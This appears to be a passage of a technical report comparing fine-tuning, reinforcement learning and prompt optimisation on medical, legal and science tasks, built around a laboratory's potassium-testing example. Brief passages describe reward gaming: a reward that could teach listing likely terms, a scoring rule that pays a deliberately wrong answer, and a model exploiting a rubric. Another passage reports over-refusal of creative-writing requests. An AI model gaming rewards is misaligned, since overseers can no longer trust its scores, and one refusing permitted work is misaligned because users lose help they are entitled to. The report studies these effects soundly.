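Fine-tuning does better when a task requires many consistent judgements. *PVminerLLM* (2026) tested models on patients' messages. The models had to extract what patients said about their care, assign codes and sub-codes to it, and mark the exact passage. The score was F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the right items and few wrong ones. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, SFT raised the F1 for sub-codes by a relative 85% compared with a carefully written prompt, and by 58% compared with the same prompt plus two examples. For marking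 passages, the relative gains were 58% and 27%.

Two examples can't illustrate every sub-code, and the fine-tuned model was trained on a whole training set ten times over. A prompt with many more examples would have been a fairer comparison. Even so, a coding scheme is probably easier to apply than to write down, like the standards the laboratory's biochemists use for a good comment to a doctor.

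SFT can also teach a model to use its prompt better. *GRACE* (2026) built 1,915 examples of legal reasoning from Canadian federal statutes and used them to fine-tune Qwen3-4B. The model became much better at citing the law when its prompt included the text of the act, but its citations became much less reliable without that text. It had apparently learned how to argue from a statute without learning the statutes' contents.

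### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) is a program that improves prompts by trial and error. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *GEPA* that a model can learn more per attempt from written feedback than from the single numerical reward used in RL.

Suppose the laboratory's starting prompt says only "Decide whether to repeat this test", and the model decides to report a result of 6.4 from a five-hour-old sample. GEPA works through these steps:

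1. It runs the model on a small batch of training questions and records the reasoning and answers.
2. A feedback program scores each answer and explains the score. Here the explanation might be "Wrong: the result is above 6.1 and the sample is more than four hours old."
3. A language model reads the prompt, the answers and the feedback, works out what went wrong, and writes a new prompt. This one might include the potassium rule.
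4. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same batch. If the score improves, it tests the prompt on a larger validation set and adds it to a pool.
5. It picks a prompt from the pool and starts again.

In the last step, GEPA keeps the prompts that score best on at least one validation question, discards any that another prompt matches or beats on every question, and chooses at random among the rest, favouring prompts that lead on more questions. This preserves a prompt that handles dialysis patients well but does badly elsewhere, so later versions can build on it. On four tasks, this rule improved the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points when the program always revised the prompt with the highest average score.

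Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on six tasks using Qwen3 8B. The scores, in percent, were:

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (using an outside model without revealing private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
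| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA's average lead over GRPO was about 6 points. GEPA used 3,936 rollouts per task on average, roughly a sixth of GRPO's 24,000. The widely quoted figure of up to 35 times fewer rollouts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678. But GRPO made the model slightly worse on that task, so the figure is weak evidence of how quickly each method can learn something useful.

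### How strong the RL baseline was

GRPO improved the average score by only 3.7 points and barely changed the result on HotpotQA. Agrawal and colleagues trained with LoRA, but its small capacity is probably not the explanation, because they report a similar result with full fine-tuning. The number of training steps may explain the small gain. In *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, including two of GEPA's developers, ran RL until accuracy levelled off or training reached 1,500 steps. They conclude that changing the prompt alone typically can't match the gains from changing the weights.

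Tiwari and colleagues did better by alternating GEPA and RL. GEPA first finds several good prompts for the current model, RL trains the model for a few steps using those prompts, and GEPA then searches again. They fitted a curve to each run to estimate where accuracy would level off. The estimates for predicting the output of computer code were 43.0% for RL and 47.4% for the combination, and those for a harder version of HoVer were 17.3% and 25.0%. The combination also changed the model less, with up to 70% lower KL divergence from the original at the same reward, presumably because the prompts supplied some of what RL would otherwise have to train into the weights.

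The two methods also received different information. In the potassium example, GEPA's feedback states the rule, while GRPO receives only a score of 0. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that richer feedback could improve a search over either prompts or weights. A fairer test would let the RL-trained model learn from the same explanations, for instance by using them in a teacher's prompt during self-distillation.

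### What an optimised prompt contains

A better prompt can improve scores without adding any domain knowledge. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. The new prompt told the model to give only the final answer, to use exact values instead of decimals, and to write multiple-choice answers in a particular form. Many of the newly correct answers had been near misses in the wrong format. On competition mathematics, *p1* (2026) found that GEPA barely changed the scores of small Qwen3 models.

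Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, tested nine versions of a similar search with Qwen3.5-9B. The best version raised accuracy on LiveBench-Math from 34.0% to 67.7%. On graduate-level science questions, the original prompt scored 65.3% and the best version scored 66.4%, but that version had kept the original prompt, so the difference was due to chance. Reading a few failures may lead a model to check its arithmetic, but it probably won't supply a chemistry fact missing from both the model and the feedback.

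When the feedback does contain new knowledge, the search can add it to the prompt. Agrawal and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write small programs for a new type of AMD processor. The programs used an average of 4.3% of the processor's capacity for parallel arithmetic. Retrieval from technical manuals raised this to 16.3%. GEPA's feedback could include relevant parts of the manuals when a program failed to compile. With a single prompt from GEPA, the programs reached 26.9% without retrieval during use. The search used the same tasks as the test, so it's unclear how well the prompt would work on other programs. The experiment did not include RL.

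Optimised prompts are also easier to reuse when a developer changes models than LoRA weights, which generally don't fit a model other than the one they were trained for. Prompts optimised with GEPA for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average on the six tasks from 53.0% to 62.0%.

### Medical knowledge and medical reasoning

A model can get a medical question wrong because it lacks a fact or because it reasons badly from the facts it has. *KNOWLEDGE or REASONING??* (2025) tries to measure these two causes separately. It trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 40,000 medical questions. SFT used full written reasoning for each question, while RL used only the correct answer, with another model as judge.

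To compute what the paper calls the knowledge index, GPT-4o divides each response into steps, identifies the medical claim in each step, and looks it up in textbooks. The index is the percentage of steps that agree with what it finds. A second measure, information gain, is the average amount by which a step makes the right answer easier for another model to predict. The results for knowledge and for accuracy on five medical exams were:

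| Training | Knowledge index | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | – |
| RL | 60.2 | – |
| SFT | 63.4 | 52.8 |
| SFT, then RL | 64.2 | 60.0 |

The paper gives conflicting accuracy figures for the original model and for RL alone, so the table leaves them out. SFT improved the knowledge index more than RL did, but it lowered information gain because the model wrote more redundant steps. RL raised information gain slightly.

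RL improved the index even though it gave the model no new medical text. The paper's explanation is that RL trains a model to avoid lines of reasoning that contain false claims. On one question about hearing loss after chemotherapy, the SFT model blamed carboplatin and described the wrong mechanism. After RL, the model correctly chose cisplatin. This fits the recall experiments by Yang, Zang and colleagues, in which RL made the model more likely to produce facts it already had.

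The knowledge index measures how often a model's claims are right, not how much the model knows, so a model could raise its score without knowing more by making fewer risky claims. The index also does not always rise with accuracy. On PubMedQA, adding RL after SFT raised accuracy from 71.2% to 78.4% but lowered the index from 59.7 to 55.0.

The same recipe worked badly on a version of the model that DeepSeek had trained on mathematics and code. That version's average accuracy was 38.1% after SFT and fell to 31.5% after RL. The paper suggests that the earlier training conflicted with the medical material.

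Other studies also differ on whether RL helps after SFT. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports further gains from RL on two sets of questions about Chinese statutes. In *StatLLaMA* (2026), a study of models for statistics, GRPO after SFT gave small, unstable improvements and often harmed general abilities. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), Qwen3-4B had to question a simulated patient, order tests and reach a diagnosis. SFT on successful consultations raised the share of correct diagnoses from 26% to 39% and the share of essential questions it asked from 39.7% to 77.5%. RL sometimes improved diagnosis further but did little to improve the model's questioning, and the gains were uncertain because there were only 50 test cases.

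### General science questions

SFT has its clearest win over RL in the work of Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeReason*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same science and general-knowledge problems with each method. On four difficult exams, the average scores were:

| Training | First dataset (%) | Second dataset (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| RL | 37.6 | 32.6 |
| SFT | 41.8 | 37.7 |
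| SFT on easier problems, then RL on harder ones | 43.8 | 39.6 |

SFT outperformed RL as the amount of training data grew. Hu and colleagues argue that science requires facts and formulas that a model is unlikely to find by trial and error, while SFT can supply them directly.

The choice of teacher complicates this. The SFT answers came from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which is the same size as the student but had already been through extensive further training. SFT therefore passed on some of the results of that training, while RL had only the original model to build on. With the second dataset, SFT also did better on mathematics, where missing facts seem less likely to be the main problem. It scored 26.3% on one competition, compared with 21.3% for RL.

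Combining the methods worked best when RL focused on problems requiring several steps of reasoning. A language model rated how much of this reasoning each problem needed, from 1 to 5. The low-rated problems covered many subjects, such as history, biology and business, while about 96% of those rated 5 were mathematics. With the first dataset, adding RL on problems rated 4 or 5 raised the score on graduate-level science from 46.8% to 50.0%, but it did not help on MMLU-Pro, where recall matters more.

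### Swiss legal translation

In Switzerland, laws appear in several languages, and translators must keep the legal meaning and terminology exact. An, Jungo and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Before Translation*, trained three small models on about 18,000 pairs of sentences from Swiss law. One version of SFT used only the translations, and another added reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. RL used GRPO, with a reward for the right format and for similarity to the reference translation. On COMET, a model-based measure of translation quality, the scores were:

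| Model | None | SFT on translations | SFT with reasoning | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 77.1 | 76.5 | 69.9 | 79.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 78.0 | 77.3 | 76.9 | 81.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 82.5 | 82.5 | 79.0 | 83.1 |

RL was the best method for all three models, and SFT did not improve results on this measure. The models could already translate. SFT pushed them toward one exact wording of each sentence, and often toward DeepSeek's way of reasoning, while RL gave partial credit to any translation that came close.

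It's less clear that lawyers would prefer the RL translations. The reward used ChrF, which counts short sequences of letters shared with the reference. A legal expert graded 240 translations from 1 to 10, and the correlation with those grades was only 0.05 for ChrF and a still weak 0.24 for COMET. The improvement on COMET at least shows the models learned more than how to raise the score used in training.

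An and colleagues also prompted several larger models to translate the sentences in the style of Swiss law. OpenAI's o3, since superseded, scored 85.9, above all the trained models. The comparison is as much between model sizes as between methods, but it is relevant to a law firm that is free to send its documents to an outside company. A firm that has to keep them on its own computers might still want to train a small model.

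### Medical facts and chains of facts

Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, combined SFT and RL to teach a model both facts and reasoning, using a medical knowledge graph. The number of hops in a question is the number of links in the graph needed to answer it. Going from a disease to a symptom takes one hop, and going from a symptom to a disease and then to a drug takes two.

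A language model wrote 24,660 multiple-choice questions, each with written reasoning, from chains of one to three facts. Kansal and Jha fine-tuned Qwen3 14B on 19,660 of these and then ran GRPO on the other 5,000. SFT was meant to supply the facts and RL to teach the model to combine them, but the SFT questions already included chains of two and three facts, so SFT also involved some combining.

The reward had two parts. A right answer earned 0.1 and a wrong one lost 1. The model could also earn up to 1.5 for mentioning the facts in the chain,

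min(1.2 × coverage + 0.3 × m, 1.5),

where coverage is the share of the chain's terms that appear in the reasoning, and m is 1 if at least two of them appear and 0 otherwise. There was also a penalty for repetition.

For example, the chain for the question of whether samples from the fourth-floor clinic need repeat tests might have the three terms "clinic", "dialysis" and "exempt". A right answer that mentions two of them earns 0.1 + 1.2 × 2/3 + 0.3 = 1.2. A right answer that mentions none earns 0.1, and a wrong answer that mentions all three earns 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The reward is therefore higher for relevant reasoning than for a lucky guess, but it could also teach a model to list likely terms.

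Kansal and Jha compared a model trained with SFT followed by RL against one trained with SFT alone on all 24,660 questions. Adding RL raised overall accuracy from 75.95% to 83.62%. The gains were 7.5 points on four-hop questions and 11.1 points on five-hop questions, both longer than any in training. On the questions rated hardest, the original model scored 19.9%, SFT 48.9%, and SFT followed by RL 56.8%. In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model, RL without SFT improved on the original but did not consistently beat SFT, and it worked best with only 5,000 questions.

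These results are good evidence that a small amount of RL after SFT can help a model combine facts, but weaker evidence that the model can now reason through any long chain. The final model scored 89.3% on five-hop questions, well above its overall average, so longer chains were apparently not harder in this test, perhaps because the longer questions contained more clues. The test questions also came from the same graph and question-writing method as the training questions, which may partly explain why the model beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on the longest chains.

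### Scores, costs and what the model already knew

The studies report costs in different ways, so the last column gives whatever is most useful for comparison:

| Task | Starting model | Scores (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent news (Ovadia and colleagues) | Mistral 7B | None 48.1, retrieval 87.5, best continued pretraining 58.8 | Longer prompts for retrieval; ten paraphrases per passage for training |
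| Health exam (Liu and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Reasoning prompt 47.8, SFT 54.2, RL 53.6 | SFT needed solutions from a larger model |
| Six mixed tasks (Agrawal and colleagues) | Qwen3 8B | Original prompt 45.2, GRPO 48.9, GEPA 54.9 | 24,000 rollouts for GRPO, 3,936 for GEPA |
| Five medical exams (*KNOWLEDGE or REASONING??*) | Qwen2.5-7B | SFT 52.8, SFT then RL 60.0 | SFT: 28 hours on eight A5000 processors; RL: 12 hours on four H100s |
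| General science (Hu and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B-Base | None 27.9, RL 37.6, SFT 41.8, both 43.8 | SFT needed answers from a further-trained model |
| Legal translation, COMET score (An and colleagues) | Qwen3.5 9B | None 78.0, SFT 77.3, RL 81.5 | Up to ten passes for SFT; one for RL, with four translations per sentence |
| Chains of medical facts (Kansal and Jha) | Qwen3 14B | SFT 76.0, SFT then RL 83.6 | 24,660 questions in each case |

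The hours for the medical exams can't be compared directly, since an H100 is a much faster processor than an A5000. The effort rollouts require depends on who or what scores them. A program may score 24,000 with little effort, but if a biochemist needed a minute to grade each comment to a doctor, 24,000 would take 400 hours and GEPA's 3,936 about 66.

Whether training is worth its cost also depends on the length of the prompt it replaces. Suppose preparing the data, training the model and testing it costs the laboratory $500. At the earlier prices, the laboratory would recover that cost in two days if training replaced sending the whole manual with every question, in about five and a half months if it replaced sending three retrieved pages, and in 17 years if it replaced a prompt containing only the potassium rule. Long answers can also use up the savings. Liu and colleagues' model averaged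 946 words per answer after SFT on general reasoning problems, compared with 232 after RL on mathematics.

Differences in the starting models' knowledge explain much of the disagreement over scores. The news events in Ovadia and colleagues' tests could not have been in the models' pretraining data, so putting the articles in the prompt helped greatly. The small model in *DeReason* probably lacked many of the facts and methods that its teacher could supply, which favoured SFT. The translation models were already competent in the languages and needed to get better at choosing among the translations they could produce, which suits RL. Kansal and Jha's model needed more medical facts before RL could teach it to combine them.

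This explanation can't easily explain why SFT also won on mathematics in *DeReason*, where the teacher's earlier training may have mattered more, or why SFT failed to improve translation, which may have had as much to do with the training settings. On the health exam, SFT and RL tied. Most of these studies infer what the starting model knew from its scores, which also depend on reasoning and answer format. A better test would sample many answers to each question before training and compare the methods separately on questions the model sometimes gets right and questions it never does.

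## Consistency, false answers and calibration

The scores in the last section are averages, so the laboratory can learn little from them about how reliable any one answer is. Two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, and the choice of method affects both how a model fails and how often.

### Two models that are both right 90% of the time

Suppose the laboratory asks two models the same 100 potassium questions eight times each, and both are right 90% of the time. Model A fails the same ten questions every time, perhaps because they all involve the dialysis ward. Model B fails each question one time in ten, at random. Model A answers 90 questions correctly all eight times, but model B would be expected to do so for only about 43 (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). One round of tests would reveal model A's weak spot, and a person could handle dialysis samples. Model B's errors could occur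 on any question. Taking the majority of five answers would raise model B's accuracy to about 99%, but it wouldn't help model A, which gives wrong answers to the same questions every time.

To measure consistency across repeats, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, average

(2p − 1)²

over all questions, where p is the share of tries that succeed on a question. Model A scores 1 and model B scores 0.64. A model that is always wrong also scores 1, so the measure is only useful alongside accuracy.

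Consistency across wordings means that a model does equally well when an instruction is rephrased without changing its meaning. Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. If a model states 90% confidence in each of 100 answers and 70 are right, the error is 0.2. A model that states 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers need checking. Abstention means declining to answer, which is useful when the answer would have been wrong.

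Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on customer-service tasks and on general assistant tasks such as web research. They ran each task five times. Accuracy improved much more than reliability between the older and newer models. Models that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run, even with random sampling switched off where possible, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled tool failures well but reworded instructions less well. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but on the assistant tasks, stated confidence became no better at separating successes from failures.

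### Sensitivity to the wording of instructions

SFT on a single instruction might make a model depend on that exact wording, or it might teach the task well enough that the wording stops mattering. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, compared models before and after SFT on judging whether a passage answers a search query. Each model ranked 100 passages per query under ten differently worded instructions, none of them identical to the training instruction. Choi scored the rankings from 0 to 1, with more credit for relevant passages near the top, and measured sensitivity as the standard deviation of the ten scores. The table gives the average score, with the standard deviation in brackets:

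| Model | Prompting only | SFT, short instruction | SFT, detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.375 (0.091) | 0.524 (0.027) | 0.502 (0.030) |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.638 (0.033) | 0.724 (0.014) | 0.710 (0.015) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.710 (0.013) | 0.741 (0.009) | 0.729 (0.019) |

With prompting alone, the smallest model scored between 0.20 and 0.48 depending on the wording. SFT cut this sensitivity to wording by more than half in the two smaller models. The largest model was already fairly stable, and its sensitivity did not change significantly after training with either the short or the detailed instruction. The difference between the two instructions was statistically significant, however, and a third instruction, also longer than the short one, gave much the same result as the detailed one. Gemma-2-9B showed a weaker difference in the same direction and Mistral-7B showed none, so the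 evidence is too mixed to conclude that short instructions are safer.

Sensitivity to wording also depends on how the model's answer is obtained. On a product-search task, Qwen3-8B became more sensitive after SFT when it wrote out its answer, but not when Choi compared the probabilities of the two possible labels. Average accuracy was similar either way. A laboratory should therefore test wordings with the output format its technicians will use.

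Choi did not test RL, but cites a 2025 paper by Aissi and colleagues, who studied RL-trained agents and found that adapting a model to one prompt can make it worse with others. Similarly, in the Sokoban experiments by Lin and colleagues, RL with fixed names for the moves worked less well when the names changed. Other models, whose weights had been edited by hand, were even less reliable under new wordings.

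RL probably does more to improve consistency across repeats, because it can make a rare right answer the usual one, as in the recall experiments by Yang and colleagues. But concentrating probability on fewer answers can also make the model repeat an error more often, which would turn some of model B's failures into the kind model A makes.

### False answers after training on unknown facts

By 2023, several researchers had suggested that SFT on facts a model doesn't know would teach it to make things up. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) was the first careful test of this, using Google's PaLM 2-S. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues collected 170 answers from the model to each factual question, using ten different sets of solved examples in the prompt. If none of the answers was right, they counted the fact as unknown. They built training sets of equal size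 with different shares of unknown facts. They then tested the trained models on other facts, which the models could only have learned in pretraining.

The models learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on new questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. When Gekhman and colleagues continued to 50 passes, the model learned everything in the training set but got worse at the test. With half the examples unknown, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8%. With all of them unknown, it fell from 37.5% to 25.8%. A straight-line formula fitted the results well:

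accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U,

where K and U are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. Learning unknown facts that make up a tenth of the training set therefore costs about 0.8 points. The harm also spread to other kinds of question. Learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at saying who founded a company.

One remedy was to stop training at the peak, and another was to remove the unknown examples. Neither suits a laboratory whose potassium rule is unknown to the model, because the model would not learn the rule. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Wrong answers fell from 57% of all questions to about 22%, but right answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%.

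### Interference between new facts and old ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with open models and looked for the cause. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on invented places and the countries they were in. Some places had names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the invented names were realistic, but by no more than 4 when they were codes. If SFT simply taught a habit of answering without knowledge, both kinds of name should have done similar harm. With 10,000 facts, mixing code-like pieces into the names gave intermediate losses, and the similarity of the activations predicted their order.

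This fits the formula for a single SFT step, in which the effect on another question depends on h · h′, the overlap between the two questions' activations. Training on "Bergadena is in Greece" also makes the model slightly more likely to place Milan in Greece. By this reasoning, a new potassium limit is more likely than a new form number to disturb what the model knows about potassium, though no one has tested rules like these.

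Kaplan and colleagues found two ways to reduce the loss of old facts during SFT. If the model only needs to learn a task, the developer can train only the attention weights. The model then learned the question format but only 1% of the unknown facts, and its accuracy on old facts was 93%, compared with 78% after ordinary SFT. If the model needs to learn the new facts, the developer can first train it for one pass on known facts and save a frozen copy, then train it on all the facts with a penalty for departing from the copy's predictions. This cut the drop in accuracy on old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as it did without the penalty. Penalties on the size of the weight changes worked much less well.

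*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with invented biographies, found that the mix of facts matters as well as the amount. When every training example about one attribute, such as people's university subjects, was unknown to the model, accuracy on known facts of that kind fell by more than half. Even a small set of unknown facts severely reduced accuracy if the training data included no known facts of the same kind. The trained models paid less attention to the person's name in the question. Adding a few known facts near the end of training restored much of this attention and reduced the errors. The laboratory could try the same by ending its training with some general questions about potassium that the model could already answer.

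### Removing unknown claims from long answers

Real training answers mix claims the model can recall with claims it can't. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split each answer in a set of 3,468 conversations into claims and wrote five questions about each factual claim. They sampled two answers to each question from the untrained model. If the model could not recall a claim consistently, another model rewrote the training answer without it, or replaced the answer with a refusal if too little was left.

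They then asked the trained models for biographies of 500 people and checked every claim against Wikipedia. The table also includes OLMo 3, an open model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training:

| Model and training | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary SFT | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT without unknown claims | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2 |
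| OLMo 3 7B, developers' SFT | 9 | 4,638 | 30.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B, then DPO | 200 | 5,230 | 45.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B, then RL | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8 |

Removing unknown claims made Qwen's biographies more accurate, but it also halved the number of true claims, because the model refused half of the requests. The model also mistakenly refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing. In OLMo, preference training with DPO accounted for most of the improvement, and RL with verifiable rewards added six points. The OLMo stages used different data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of each method.

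In a more controlled test, Becker and colleagues changed only the share of known claims and kept the number of refusals in the training data at 302. The model refused to write 214 biographies when trained on known claims alone, 13 when half of the claims were unknown, and 4 when all of them were. It seems to have learned to answer whether or not it knew the facts, which is the explanation that Kaplan and colleagues argued against. Both results can be right because they concern different errors. Kaplan and colleagues counted only questions that the model could answer before training, while the model probably never knew much about many of the people in the biography test. SFT on unknown facts may both damage old knowledge and make the model less likely to refuse when it lacks the knowledge to answer.

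### Invented answers about a supplied document

Putting the manual in the prompt avoids these effects of training, but a model can still invent a rule that isn't in the manual. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models on documents generated from a database so that a program could score the answers. Some questions deliberately asked about people or things that appeared nowhere in the documents, or about details that a particular document left out.

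With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best model invented an answer to 1.19% of the trap questions, and other leading models to 5–7%. Rates nearly tripled at 128,000 tokens. At 200,000 tokens, about the length of the laboratory's 400-page manual, all 11 models tested invented answers to more than 10% of them. In the laboratory, the share of all answers that are invented would also depend on how often technicians ask about things the manual doesn't cover.

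A model could be good at finding facts and still invent answers. Qwen3-235B-A22B answered about 89% of all questions correctly at the shortest length but invented answers to about 23% of the trap questions. Switching off random sampling, a common precaution, gave the best overall accuracy in about 60% of cases, but most models invented fewer answers with some randomness. Roig works for a company that sells AI systems to businesses. The study left out closed models and models released in the past several months, so the best current models may do better.

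Errors about what a document does contain are harder to score, because they can occur in many places in a long answer. The grounding test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) has other models judge whether a long answer is consistent with a supplied document of up to 32,000 tokens, in fields including medicine, law and finance. Training can make these errors more common. In the *MIXSD* experiments, ordinary SFT left a small model unable to use most of the facts in its prompt.

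The laboratory can add trick questions to its own tests, such as one that asks for a magnesium limit when the manual gives none. It should mark "The manual gives no limit" as the correct answer.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward favours guessing

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being right about a threshold. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, guessing earns 0.2 on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so RL favours the guess. If a wrong answer costs 1, guessing earns

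0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6,

and abstaining, at 0, is better. More generally, with a penalty of λ for a wrong answer, guessing pays only when the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). A penalty of 1 sets this limit at 50%, and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90%.

GRPO uses these rewards to update the model's weights. Suppose one of eight rollouts gives the right threshold, five give wrong ones and two abstain. Under the right-or-wrong reward, the abstentions have the same advantage as the wrong answers, −0.38, so training makes both less likely. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the right answer has an advantage of 2.12, the abstentions 0.71 and the wrong answers −0.71. Training now makes abstaining more likely, but only because some rollouts abstained. A model that never writes "I don't know" would first need some SFT examples or an instruction in its prompt.

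### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Instead of abstaining, a model can answer and state how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to do this with the reward

r = a − (q − a)²,

where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. The squared term is called the Brier score. For an answer with a 20% chance of being right, claiming certainty earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while claiming 20% earns 0.2 − 0.16 = 0.04. If p is the true chance of being right, the best confidence to state is always p, and it earns p² on average. Since p² grows with p, the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

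Some penalties for bad calibration lack this property. If Damani and colleagues had used the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, a guess honestly reported as 20% likely to be correct would earn about −0.30 on average. The model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero, which would earn 0.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on questions that require combining two paragraphs, and removed one or both of the paragraphs from many of the prompts so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. They also tested it on six other sets of questions. For comparison, they trained a separate model to predict when the answers of the ordinary RL model were right:

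| Training | Accuracy, trained task (%) | Calibration error | Accuracy, other tasks (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| RL, right-or-wrong reward | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate confidence model | 63.0 | 0.07 | 53.9 | 0.24 |
| RL, calibration reward | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

The calibration reward made the model's stated confidence much better calibrated, with almost no loss of accuracy. The evidence that ordinary RL harms calibration is less clear. Calibration error rose on the other tasks but fell on the trained task, apparently because accuracy rose towards a confidence that was already too high. The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because ordinary RL never trained the model to state a confidence. The separate confidence model is a better comparison, and it came close to the calibration reward on the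 trained task. An error of 0.21 on the other tasks is still large, so a laboratory that trains a model on potassium questions shouldn't trust its stated confidence about sodium without testing it.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on difficult mathematics problems with each part alone. With the correctness reward, accuracy was 21.3% and the calibration error was 0.49. With the Brier score, accuracy was only 0.13%, but the calibration error was 0.006 because the model accurately reported that its answers were almost certain to be wrong. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps both parts and has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

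Calibrated confidence gives the laboratory more flexibility than training the model to abstain. The laboratory can send every answer with confidence below 90% to a biochemist, and change that limit later without retraining. If the model is trained to abstain with a penalty for wrong answers, the choice of λ fixes the limit during training.

### Finding and correcting an error

Suppose the model wrongly gives a technician 6.5 as the potassium limit. If the laboratory's rules are supplied in the prompt, the laboratory can read what the model received. The search may have returned last year's page, or the model may have received the right page and failed to use it. The laboratory can correct the page or delete a suspect passage, then ask again within seconds. It needs to ask a few times, because a random error may disappear even if the edit had no effect.

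After SFT, the laboratory can search its training set for "6.5". The claim-by-claim check of Becker and colleagues is more thorough because it catches claims in any wording and flags those the model didn't know before training. But a match doesn't prove that the example caused the error, and the search may miss the real cause. In the experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, the examples that led the model to put Milan in Greece never mentioned Milan. A wrong potassium limit could likewise come from training on other tests with similar rules, or from a textbook in the original pretraining data. After correcting the data, the laboratory also has to train and test the model again.

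RL leaves less to search. The scoring code or rubric is readable, and an error in it, such as "6.5" typed for "6.1", is easy to correct. But the laboratory can't tell from the scores alone whether the model earned them by using a wrong limit or exploiting a rubric, so it should save the rollouts along with their scores. It can then find the point in training when "6.5" became common, see which questions the model was rewarded on for using it, and add questions where a limit of 6.1 leads to a different decision than a limit of 6.5.
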